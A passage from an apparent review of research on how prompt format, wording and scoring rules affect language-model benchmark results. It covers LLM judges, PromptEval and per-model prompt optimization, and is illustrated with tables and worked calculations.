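| Model | MMLU, layouts | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, layouts | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
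| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

An index of 1.12 means the probability per token typically changes by a factor of about 3, compared with about 1.2 for an index of 0.16. Layout mattered far more than wording on multiple-choice questions, but wording usually mattered slightly more on open requests. The gap on MMLU may be exaggerated because the models generated five tokens even though the answer is a single letter, so some of the index may reflect what a model writes after its answer.

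Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced Mistral-7B's sensitivity to layout from 1.22 to 0.20, and further examples made little difference. The large spreads that Sclar and colleagues found in few-shot prompts need not conflict with this result, because every prompt in their main experiment already had at least one example, so the experiment couldn't measure the benefit of adding the first. One example doesn't always help much, since the chat version of Mistral-7B improved only from 1.46 to 1.39.

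Larger models and chat versions weren't reliably less sensitive to format. Training on varied prompts seems to help more. When Chatterjee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written in many templates, its sensitivity to layout on MMLU fell to 0.23. Consistent with this, the graph models that Herbst and colleagues tested had learned from a single notation and were especially sensitive to changes in it.

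The index takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompt versions. It also requires the probabilities of whole replies, which many commercial services don't provide. A high value doesn't always matter in practice, since a graph controller that receives "Vistula" from either version of a prompt will do the same thing next.

### Why format might matter

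One explanation is that models are biased toward certain answers regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favored labels that appeared often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data, so it would tend to choose "United States" over "Saint Lucia". A change of order or format can strengthen or weaken these biases. Their remedy, calibration, measures the bias on a meaningless input and then corrects for it in the real answers. In Voronov and colleagues' tests, calibration usually raised accuracy but didn't remove the dependence on templates.

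Familiarity might also explain some of the sensitivity to prompts. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) propose in *Demystifying Prompts In Language Models Via Perplexity Estimation* that a prompt works better when its language is more familiar to the model. Consistent with this, Mizrahi and colleagues found that four OpenAI models scored higher with a benchmark's original instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. The models may have seen the original instructions in training, but those instructions may also just be clearer. Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain why the best templates differ between models trained on the same data.

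A prompt's format also affects a model's internal state. Sclar and colleagues recorded LLaMA-2-7B's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes just before writing its first token. From a summary of these numbers, a simple classifier identified which of ten formats the prompt had used with at least 98% accuracy on every task. Tasks whose formats were easier to distinguish tended to have larger spreads, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.42 and 0.56.

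Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to turn this into a mathematical explanation. They treat the model as a smooth function from a hidden state to the log-probability of the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, y a possible next token, and g the gradient at h₀, which describes how fast the log-probability changes in each direction. For small differences, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

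```
log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)  ≈  g · (h₁ − h₀)
```

The size of the right-hand side can't exceed the length of the gradient g times the distance between h₀ and h₁. If g has length 0.1 and the two states are 20 apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 2, or a factor of about seven in probability. This limit would be near zero for a model that mapped equivalent prompts to nearby states.

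Liu and Chu found the opposite in 11 small models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. However, they rescaled the image vectors to length 1 but apparently not the language model vectors, since two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. Hidden states often get longer in later layers of a language model, which would increase the distance even if the two prompts' vectors still pointed in similar directions.

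A high limit also doesn't mean that the probability changes much. If the two states differ in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the probability stays the same however far apart they are. The approximation is reliable only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may be too large.

To test for a causal effect, Liu and Chu ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state partway through the layers with the state from the other version, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. The result is real but unsurprising, because copying one prompt's hidden state into the other should make the outputs more alike, especially in later layers. It doesn't explain why a colon changes the hidden state so much.

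The 12 test prompts also differ in more than form. Some end with "Answer:" or tell the model to reply with a letter, while others stop after the last option. The first kind should make a model give the letter B a higher probability, so part of the measured sensitivity is a sensible response to clearer instructions.

### Older models and short answers

Most of these experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier, with between 80 million and 70 billion parameters. The main commercial exception is GPT-3.5. Liu and Chu's analysis is recent, but it only covers models with up to 4 billion parameters. None of the experiments measured how small format changes, such as a missing colon, affect today's leading models. Stronger models varied less in the notation tests by McMillan and Canedo, which suggests that the effect may have shrunk.

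The tasks are also narrow. Most of the evidence comes from choosing a label or giving a very short answer, although Sclar and colleagues also found variation when LLaMA-2-7B wrote whole sentences. One of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks uses structured data, a set of questions about a table of penguins, and the model rankings agreed fairly well there (W = 0.83). None of the main tests had a model write SQL or search a knowledge graph. Choosing a relation from a list is close to a multiple-choice question, so the findings probably apply best to that step, particularly when the controller uses a small model.

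Scoring is the most disputed part of the evidence. Sclar and colleagues and Voronov and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of fixed labels, while Mizrahi and colleagues used string matching and a benchmark's own scoring program. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) challenges the whole case, arguing that such rules create much of the measured variation. The choice of rule does matter. When Sclar and colleagues required the start of the reply to match the expected answer, their median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Many replies that failed under that rule matched none of the valid options.

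## The case that scoring exaggerates the instability, and what newer tests show

A benchmark score depends on both the model's answer and the rule used to score it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the instability in earlier studies comes from the scoring rule. They gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates and scored the answers twice, once with heuristic rules and once with an LLM judge.

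Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA-Diamond. The other three require free-form answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA). For the science tests, the templates differ in the instruction, the option labels and the reply format. One specifies the reply as "Answer: [choice]", while another numbers the options and ends with "Response:".

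On the multiple-choice tests, the heuristic rule compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and checked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

Under the heuristic rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated.

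| Benchmark | Heuristic, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns give the fairer comparison. The three commercial models scored well above the open ones on ARC-Challenge, so almost any template would rank them on top, which raises the correlation. On GPQA-Diamond, the order of the four open models still changed considerably from template to template when the judge scored the answers. With four models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, and swapping both the top two and the bottom two gives 0.6, so an average of 0.50 means larger changes. But GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

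Fixed rules did as well as the judge on MATH, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. The MATH rule simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent. The trouble therefore seems to come from rules that miss equivalent answers, not from fixed rules in general.

### How a right answer loses its mark

Hua and colleagues give an example from the word-overlap score used for NarrativeQA. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A template that led the model to write the number in digits would double the score for the same answer.

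Multiple-choice scoring can go wrong in another way, because the rule never looks at a written reply. One of the templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose the right answer is B and the model's probabilities for the next word are these:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| I | 0.970 |
| A | 0.004 |
| B | 0.002 |

If the model wrote a reply, it might well be "I have chosen option B". A rule that compares how likely each letter is to come immediately after the prompt would rank A above B and mark the question wrong. Hua and colleagues don't specify which strings their rule compared, but a failure of this kind would explain why Gemma-2's lowest score was 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Gemma-2 averaged 90% under the judge.

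The same thing happened with older models. When the judge replaced the heuristic rule, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.141 to 0.018, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Earlier studies may therefore have underestimated the stability of the models they tested. However, Hua and colleagues didn't rescore the formats that FormatSpread generated, so their results don't show how much of those spreads a judge would remove.

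### Stable averages and changing answers

The paper contains one figure that can't be right. It gives 0.17 as the range of Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge, alongside the standard deviation of 0.005. If the highest and lowest of twelve scores are 0.17 apart, the deviation is smallest when the other ten lie exactly halfway between them, and even then it is

```
sqrt( (0.085² + 0.085²) / 12 ) = 0.035
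```

That is seven times the reported value. A range of 0.017 would fit, so this is probably a misplaced decimal point, and it doesn't affect the main result.

The human check raises a more serious problem. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The table shows how often the twelve answers to a question were all correct or all wrong.

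| Benchmark | Same mark under all twelve templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates barely affect correctness. But for 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. A steady average can hide such changes. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with one template, then misses ten of those but gets ten others right with another, it scores 70% both times even though 20 answers switched between right and wrong.

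The 73% also makes any two templates look less alike than they are, because one odd result among twelve is enough to count against a question. The students' marks allow a better estimate. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and for right-or-wrong marks, two randomly chosen templates disagree on this share of questions:

```
(1 − kappa) × 2p(1 − p)
```

Here p is the share of answers that are right. Since 2p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.5, the overall kappa of 0.81 means that two templates disagree on at most about 9% of questions. For GPQA-Diamond, where kappa is 0.67, the limit is about 16%. Such changes may cancel out on a leaderboard, but they matter to someone who asks a question only once. These limits also don't count cases where the model moves from one wrong option to another. The MATH figure needs some caution because those templates changed the worked examples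 as well as the wording.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measures how much of this variation an average conceals. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst template on a single question, averaged over all questions. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. Then

```
hidden share = 1 − global gap / local gap
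```

If one template gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second, both score 50%, so the global gap is 0, but the local gap is 1 and the hidden share is 100%. Across four small open models and eleven datasets, the hidden share averaged 54%. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, it was 15%, because a few templates did badly on almost every question.

### Can a judge hide real errors?

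A judge that accepts wrong answers could make a model look steadier than it is. Suppose the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

```
a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × f
```

Any true difference between two templates is then multiplied by 1 − f − g. With f = 0.10 and g = 0.02, a real drop of 10 points would be measured as 8.8. To shrink a standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005, f and g would have to add up to about 98%. Hua and colleagues' judge made far fewer errors than that on multiple-choice questions, where it agreed almost perfectly with the human majority (a kappa of 0.98 or higher). Unless its errors depended heavily on the template, leniency can't explain the ARC-Challenge result.

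The judge was less reliable on NarrativeQA, where its kappa with the human majority was 0.67 and the students also agreed with each other less often. A judge's flexibility is most useful for free-form answers, but its marks are also hardest to check on them.

Changing the judge can also change the measured sensitivity. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a deviation of 0.020 when Gemini judged the replies and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did. The results for the other six models barely changed.

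Judges are sensitive to the wording of their own instructions, too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, which separates the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, it repeated its rating 91.6% of the time with identical wording and 73.6% with different wording, so rewording lowered agreement by 18 points.

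The average loss across judges was also about 18 points for coherence. It was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Only the first two losses were clearly above the researchers' two-point threshold once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

Of these tasks, judging whether a statement is true is the closest to marking short answers. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Unlike the judges in *Flaw or Artifact?*, these judges had no correct answer to compare with, so 5.7 points probably overstates the problem for ordinary marking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that one OpenAI judge kept the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions after the instruction changed, and another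 did so on 7. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and the second instruction also added steps for the judge to follow.

Hua and colleagues gave the judge the same instruction for every template on a benchmark, so its wording can't by itself have caused differences between templates. Two research groups with different judging instructions could still score the same replies differently.

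Sadrieh objects to option probabilities for the opposite reason, arguing that they can hide instability. A model may keep assigning the highest probability to the right option while its written answer changes from one template to the next. In the thesis, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with scores based on option probabilities than with scores based on written answers. Both objections can be correct, because a badly matched template can make the probabilities meaningless, and comparing only the valid options can miss changes in what the model would write.

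Sadrieh's main score measures word overlap, so it can penalize a correct answer that uses different words. But Sadrieh also read some of the replies. In a dataset with two possible answers, the models always wrote one of the two, so the differences there were real changes in the answer.

### Which changes matter, and for which questions

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, avoid some of the scoring problems by converting every reply to a standard letter. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on questions with a correct answer and on survey questions about opinions and values. For each question, their consistency score is the share of prompt versions that produce the model's most common answer.

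| Change | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Near-synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |

The averages are 84.9% and 78.7%. The first row is hard to interpret because a model that always chose the same option would give a different letter whenever that option moved. Kamal and colleagues don't make clear whether they converted the letters back to the original options. Without that row, the averages rise to 91.0% and 86.3%, so opinion questions are still less stable, but by a smaller margin.

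Layout and labels changed more answers than paraphrasing did, even on questions with a correct answer. Since the comparison uses standardized letters, rigid text matching probably doesn't explain most of this. Database and graph questions also have correct answers, so the first column is the better guide for them.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that small changes of wording make models unsafe for clinical use, but the evidence is weak. The study covers GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, with 100 questions per condition. Its conclusion states that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but these figures appear to be the share of valid replies, not correct ones. The other main scores compare the reply's text with a reference answer, so a correct reply can lose points for using different words. Some of the wording changes may also alter the meaning.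 One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

### Stronger models

Leading models are still sensitive to some changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made several kinds of changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

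| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The extra characters are spaces, line breaks and quotation marks, so the second column comes closest to measuring the effect of layout alone. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 22. The models had to reply with an option's letter, and these averages don't separate wrong choices from replies the program couldn't read. Taking the most harmful change in each group also gives a worst case, not a typical loss.

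The first column includes typos, merged words and missing small words. Human annotators and an LLM judge found that almost all the altered questions kept the information needed to answer them. Such text is still harder to read, though, and differs from the tidy prompt changes that a program writes.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. If a model answers one question correctly under eight of ten versions of the prompt, the variance within that question is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If it is always right or always wrong, the variance is zero. They average these values and divide by the total variance over all questions and versions. The result is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so some of the measured prompt sensitivity may be random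 variation between runs.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even one between two nearly equal models. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the rankings largely intact, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, while adding quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.73.

The newest model tested is GPT-5.4. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one character in 10% of the words. GPT-5.4's average over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning set to high, the average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding fillers such as "um" barely affected the open models, so prompt length doesn't explain the losses.

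Some of these typos change the correct answer, as when "60 snowballs" becomes "70 snowballs". Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures in arithmetic. The size of the effect also varied between their experiments. With 10% of words mistyped, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.8% on arithmetic in the main test and 64.2% in a later control, although its scores on clean questions were almost the same in both.

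Reasoning doesn't reliably protect against changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Results were better on the causal problems in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed across eight conditions and step-by-step reasoning made several other models steadier. A model that reasons at length can work out what an awkward instruction means, but it may be unable to recover a number that a typo has replaced.

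### Changes inside the model

Even when the answer stays the same, the computation behind it may not. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined this in 50 open models. They mask words in a question and its options, then measure how the model's score for the right answer changes. The interaction between two words is the part of their joint effect that the words don't have separately:

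```
I(lay, eggs) = v(lay, eggs) − v(lay) − v(eggs) + v(neither)
```

Here v is the log-odds of the right answer when only the listed words are visible. If the four values are 1.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0, the interaction is 0.9. The method also measures interactions among larger groups of words, then repeats the measurements after a small change to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers".

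Qin and colleagues count an interaction as unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or shrinks by more than half. In their example cases, 60–80% of the important interactions were unstable even though the model's answer stayed the same.

This shows that the template affects the computation, but not that the answer was close to changing. An interaction among ten words is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so small independent changes in those scores could make the total vary about 32 times as much as a single score. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, which may partly reflect this arithmetic. Still, models with more stable interactions also tended to give more consistent answers.

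By this measure, sensitivity was lower with instruction training, a larger model, at least one worked example in the prompt, and a dense design, which uses all of the model's parameters for every token. The first worked example usually helped most. Chatterjee and colleagues also found this for one of their models, but they found no reliable benefit from size or chat training, so those two effects may depend on how researchers measure sensitivity.

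### Training models to ignore the template

Sadrieh tried to reduce prompt sensitivity through training. When a model learns from several templates at once, each template produces its own adjustment to every parameter. In a small Llama model, at least two templates produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, so opposing ones partly cancel out.

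A method called Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest adjustments. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If the adjustments from three templates are +4, +3 and −1, and none is discarded, the ordinary average is 2 but Prompt-TIES uses 3.5.

On datasets the models hadn't trained on, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved the variation within questions for the two smallest models. This advantage disappeared with two 8-billion-parameter models, for which the training adjusted only small added components. Greater consistency didn't always mean better answers. On one question Sadrieh inspected, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer under every template.

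### Marking queries and graph answers

Execution accuracy avoids many of these scoring problems because it compares query results, and "SELECT COUNT(*)" and "SELECT COUNT(order_id)" return the same number on the orders table. The MATH rule, which was as stable as the judge, is similar in this respect.

However, the program first has to find the query in the reply. The model may return a bare query when the prompt is "Return only SQL" but add an explanation when the prompt is "Write an SQL query". If the program passes the whole reply to the database, the explanation could cause a syntax error, and the score would drop even though the model wrote the same query both times.

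In graph questions, strict name matching can cause similar errors if one template leads the model to answer "Vistula" and another "the Vistula River". If the model chooses from a candidate list, it can return an option number, which the program converts back to the entity. Otherwise, scoring needs a list of alternative names or a judge.

Whether an unreadable reply counts as the model's failure depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a model chooses the right relation 80 times out of 100 with each of two templates, but with the second, 15 of the correct replies are in a form that the graph controller can't match. A judge would give both templates 80%. Shan and Luo's controller closes the path when it can't match a reply, so it would follow the right relation 80 times with the first template and 65 times with the second.

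A better parser could recover those 15 replies, but it couldn't fix a wrong relation. Researchers should therefore count unreadable replies separately from wrong answers. The newer tests didn't cover SQL or graph search, so it is still unknown how common each problem is in those tasks.

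## Which prompts should count when models are compared

Even with perfect scoring, we still have to decide which prompts to use when comparing models. Suppose a designer is choosing a model for the relation-selection step of a graph search. The designer writes five equivalent prompts and tests two models with each. These invented scores are the percentages of relations chosen correctly.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
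|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 88 | 64 | 91 | 62 |
| Model B | 71 | 70 | 66 | 76 | 72 |

The better model depends on how the designer summarizes the table.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 only | 60 | 71 | B |
| Mean | 73 | 71 | A |
| Median | 64 | 71 | B |
| Worst prompt | 60 | 66 | B |
| Best prompt | 91 | 76 | A |

Researchers have proposed three ways to choose the prompts: use one fixed prompt for every model, use a sample of prompts, or find the best prompt for each model.

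### One fixed prompt for every model

Testing with a fixed prompt takes only one run per model, and anyone can repeat it. Without such a standard, published scores can be impossible to compare. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published results on the science test ARC-Challenge. On one leaderboard, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B scored 60.2%, almost a tie. The Llama 3 developers reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same two models. Both sources used 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard measured how likely each answer was as a continuation of the question, while the developers listed the options with letters.

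The OLMES standard specifies the prompts for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In most of them, "Question:" comes before the question and "Answer:" after it. Every model gets the same five hand-picked examples for a task, with the right answers spread evenly over the options. OLMES also puts a space before each option letter, because many models process "A" differently at the start of a line.

Fixed prompts also suit people who want models to be interchangeable. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* that the designers of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, chose plain prompts because they didn't want developers to rely on "model-specific incantations". A company that expects to change models often without rewriting its prompts has the same interest.

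The weakness of a fixed prompt is that it may happen to suit one model. Model B wins if prompt 1 becomes the standard and model A wins if prompt 2 does, and repeating the test with the same prompt would give the same winner. Even OLMES allows questions to be posed with or without lettered options, because weaker models often can't handle the letters. On ARC-Challenge, it scores Llama3-8B with lettered options and Falcon-7B without them. This is sensible, but it is already a step toward giving each model the prompt that suits it.

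### A sample of prompts

A sample of prompts gives a better estimate than a single prompt of what people can expect when they write their own. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers report the mean over many paraphrases when they present a new model. The median is the score of a typical prompt, and a low quantile is the score an unlucky user might get. If the 5% quantile is 52%, for example, about one prompt in twenty scores 52% or less. The worst score matters most when users write the prompts and a failure has serious consequences, but it comes from a single prompt and tends to fall as the sample grows.

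Estimating the mean can take little computation. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, they gave each question a randomly chosen paraphrase, so one pass through the questions took about as much computation as testing a single prompt. They repeated this 20 times. The oldest model, davinci, scored 21 points higher with the benchmark's original instructions than its estimated average, so a published score based on those instructions would have been a poor guide for most users.

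They also found that the paraphrases don't need to be checked by hand. About 10–16% of the automatic paraphrases were faulty, but removing them barely changed the model rankings. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after was about 0.95 or higher, excluding one task with an apparent scoring error. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

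However, the result depends on who chose the sample. If the designer hadn't thought of prompt 4, model A's mean would be 68.5 and model B's 69.75, so B would win. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows the same problem on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, where adding battles with Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Selecting prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content also moved models up by as many as 14 places, so filtering out unusual languages wouldn't prevent this. These prompts were different questions rather than different layouts of one question, but a developer could influence a sample of layouts in the same way by contributing many that resemble the model's training data.

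If an LLM judge marks the answers, the comparison should also sample different wordings of the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had four models answer reading-comprehension questions and evaluated the answers with five wordings of the judge's prompt. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last.

### PromptEval: estimating the whole distribution

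Testing 100 templates on 250 questions takes 25,000 answers for each model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the templates from a small part of this grid. It works as follows:

1. The program selects a small number of template-question pairs, such as 200. It repeatedly takes a template with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with a question that has the fewest, which keeps the coverage even.
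2. The model answers these 200 prompts, and the program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The program fits a number θ to each template, for how well it works, and a number β to each question, for how hard it is.
4. For each template, the program keeps the marks it has and predicts the missing ones. The average of the two kinds together is the template's estimated score.
5. The program sorts the 100 estimated scores and reads off the mean, the median or any other quantile.

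The formula in step 3 comes from educational testing, where it helps to compare students who answered different questions:

```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))
```

A template with θ = 1 has a 69% chance of success on a question with β = 0.2, and a template with θ = 0 has a 45% chance.

With 200 answers and 100 templates, each template gets only two answers. A simple average would score every template at 0%, 50% or 100% and make the model look wildly unstable. Suppose instead that both answers for a template are right and PromptEval predicts an average of 68% on the other 248 questions. The estimated score is then

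```
(2 + 248 × 0.68) / 250 = 68.3%
```

Nearly all of that estimate comes from the fitted formula. The best versions of PromptEval therefore also use features of the templates, such as their punctuation or a numerical summary of their wording, so that results from one template help estimate performance on similar ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they had the complete grids, including results from 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU. On average, 200 answers covered 0.88% of the grid for an MMLU subject. That was usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but the extreme quantiles needed more answers. They calculated that accurate estimates require two to four times as much evaluation as testing a single prompt. Every version of the method generally did much better than simple averages from the same number of answers.

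The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question. It can't represent a template that improves answers to questions about dates but worsens answers to questions that require counting, although such errors may partly cancel out in an average. PromptEval also takes the list of templates as given, so it makes a large sample practical to evaluate but doesn't make it representative. Its estimates are least reliable at the extremes, which makes it less useful to someone worried about the worst case.

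In the complete MMLU grid, scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was typically about 10 points. A single prompt may therefore be adequate for existing leaderboards that report a broad average, but not for a narrow task like choosing relations in a graph.

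### The best prompt for each model

A designer who will use one prompt in one application has little reason to care about a model's average performance across prompts. A graph controller, for example, fills the same template thousands of times, so its designer can look for the template that suits each model and compare the models at their best. This is the strongest argument for using maximum performance, which measures what a model can do even if some prompts are badly worded.

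Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for platforms that need a model to be both capable and consistent. With accuracy written as a number between 0 and 1, the formulas are

```
saturation = 1 − (maximum − mean)
combined score = maximum × saturation
```

Model A scores 0.91 × 0.82 = 0.75 and model B scores 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.72, so A ranks higher even though its performance is less even. However, once the maximum is more than halfway from the mean to 1, raising it further without changing the mean lowers the combined score. For example, a model with a mean of 0.40 and a maximum of 0.70 gets 0.49, but one with the same mean and a maximum of 0.90 gets 0.45. Reporting the maximum and the mean separately avoids this problem.

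Finding the best prompt by hand for every model would take too long, so recent studies use automatic optimizers. Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks with HELM's standard prompts and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives came from optimizers, one that searches for good worked examples and another that searches for instructions and examples together.

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
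|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% | 0 |
| Same instruction in a structured layout | 61.4% | 138 |
| Structured layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| Optimized prompts, average of two methods | 66.3% | about 1,800 |

Step-by-step reasoning accounts for almost all of the gain. The optimizers added only 0.1 points on average and sometimes lowered scores. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with step-by-step reasoning but 56.5% with one optimizer's prompt. That optimizer had only 35 MMLU-Pro questions for training and 35 for choosing among candidate prompts.

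Giving each model its best prompt changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the standard prompt (34.0% to 21.0%). With each model's best prompt, that lead disappeared, leaving a gap too small to matter (34.7% to 35.3%). Most of this change reflects how much the models reasoned rather than how well the wording suited them, because o3 Mini always reasons before it answers, while this version of Claude did so only when prompted. Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions, which slightly inflates all the best scores.

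Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, optimized the instructions for five unnamed models on eight tasks. Kendall's tau between the model rankings before and after optimization averaged only 0.23. In one task, which is close to text-to-SQL, the model turns a request into a JSON description of a database query. On that task, Model E's score rose from 62.5% to 72.6%, which moved it from fourth place to first, and tau was zero.

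That result is weak evidence. The task has only 56 examples, all in the test set. The optimizer used 47 examples for training and 7 for validation, so these must have included many or all of the test questions. The table of results also lists the same optimized scores for MMLU as for the arithmetic test GSM8K, apparently by mistake. Leaving out MMLU gives an average tau of 0.21, so the error barely affects the overall finding. But with only five models, some of which were nearly tied at the start, chance could account for many of the changes in rank.

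Some of the improvements also came from making replies fit the scoring rule. The GSM8K rule takes the last number in a reply as the answer. Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but it ended with "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", so its answer was recorded as 10. The optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end. Model E had a similar problem on the database task, where explanations around the JSON caused an error in the scoring program.

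### Equal budgets and fresh questions

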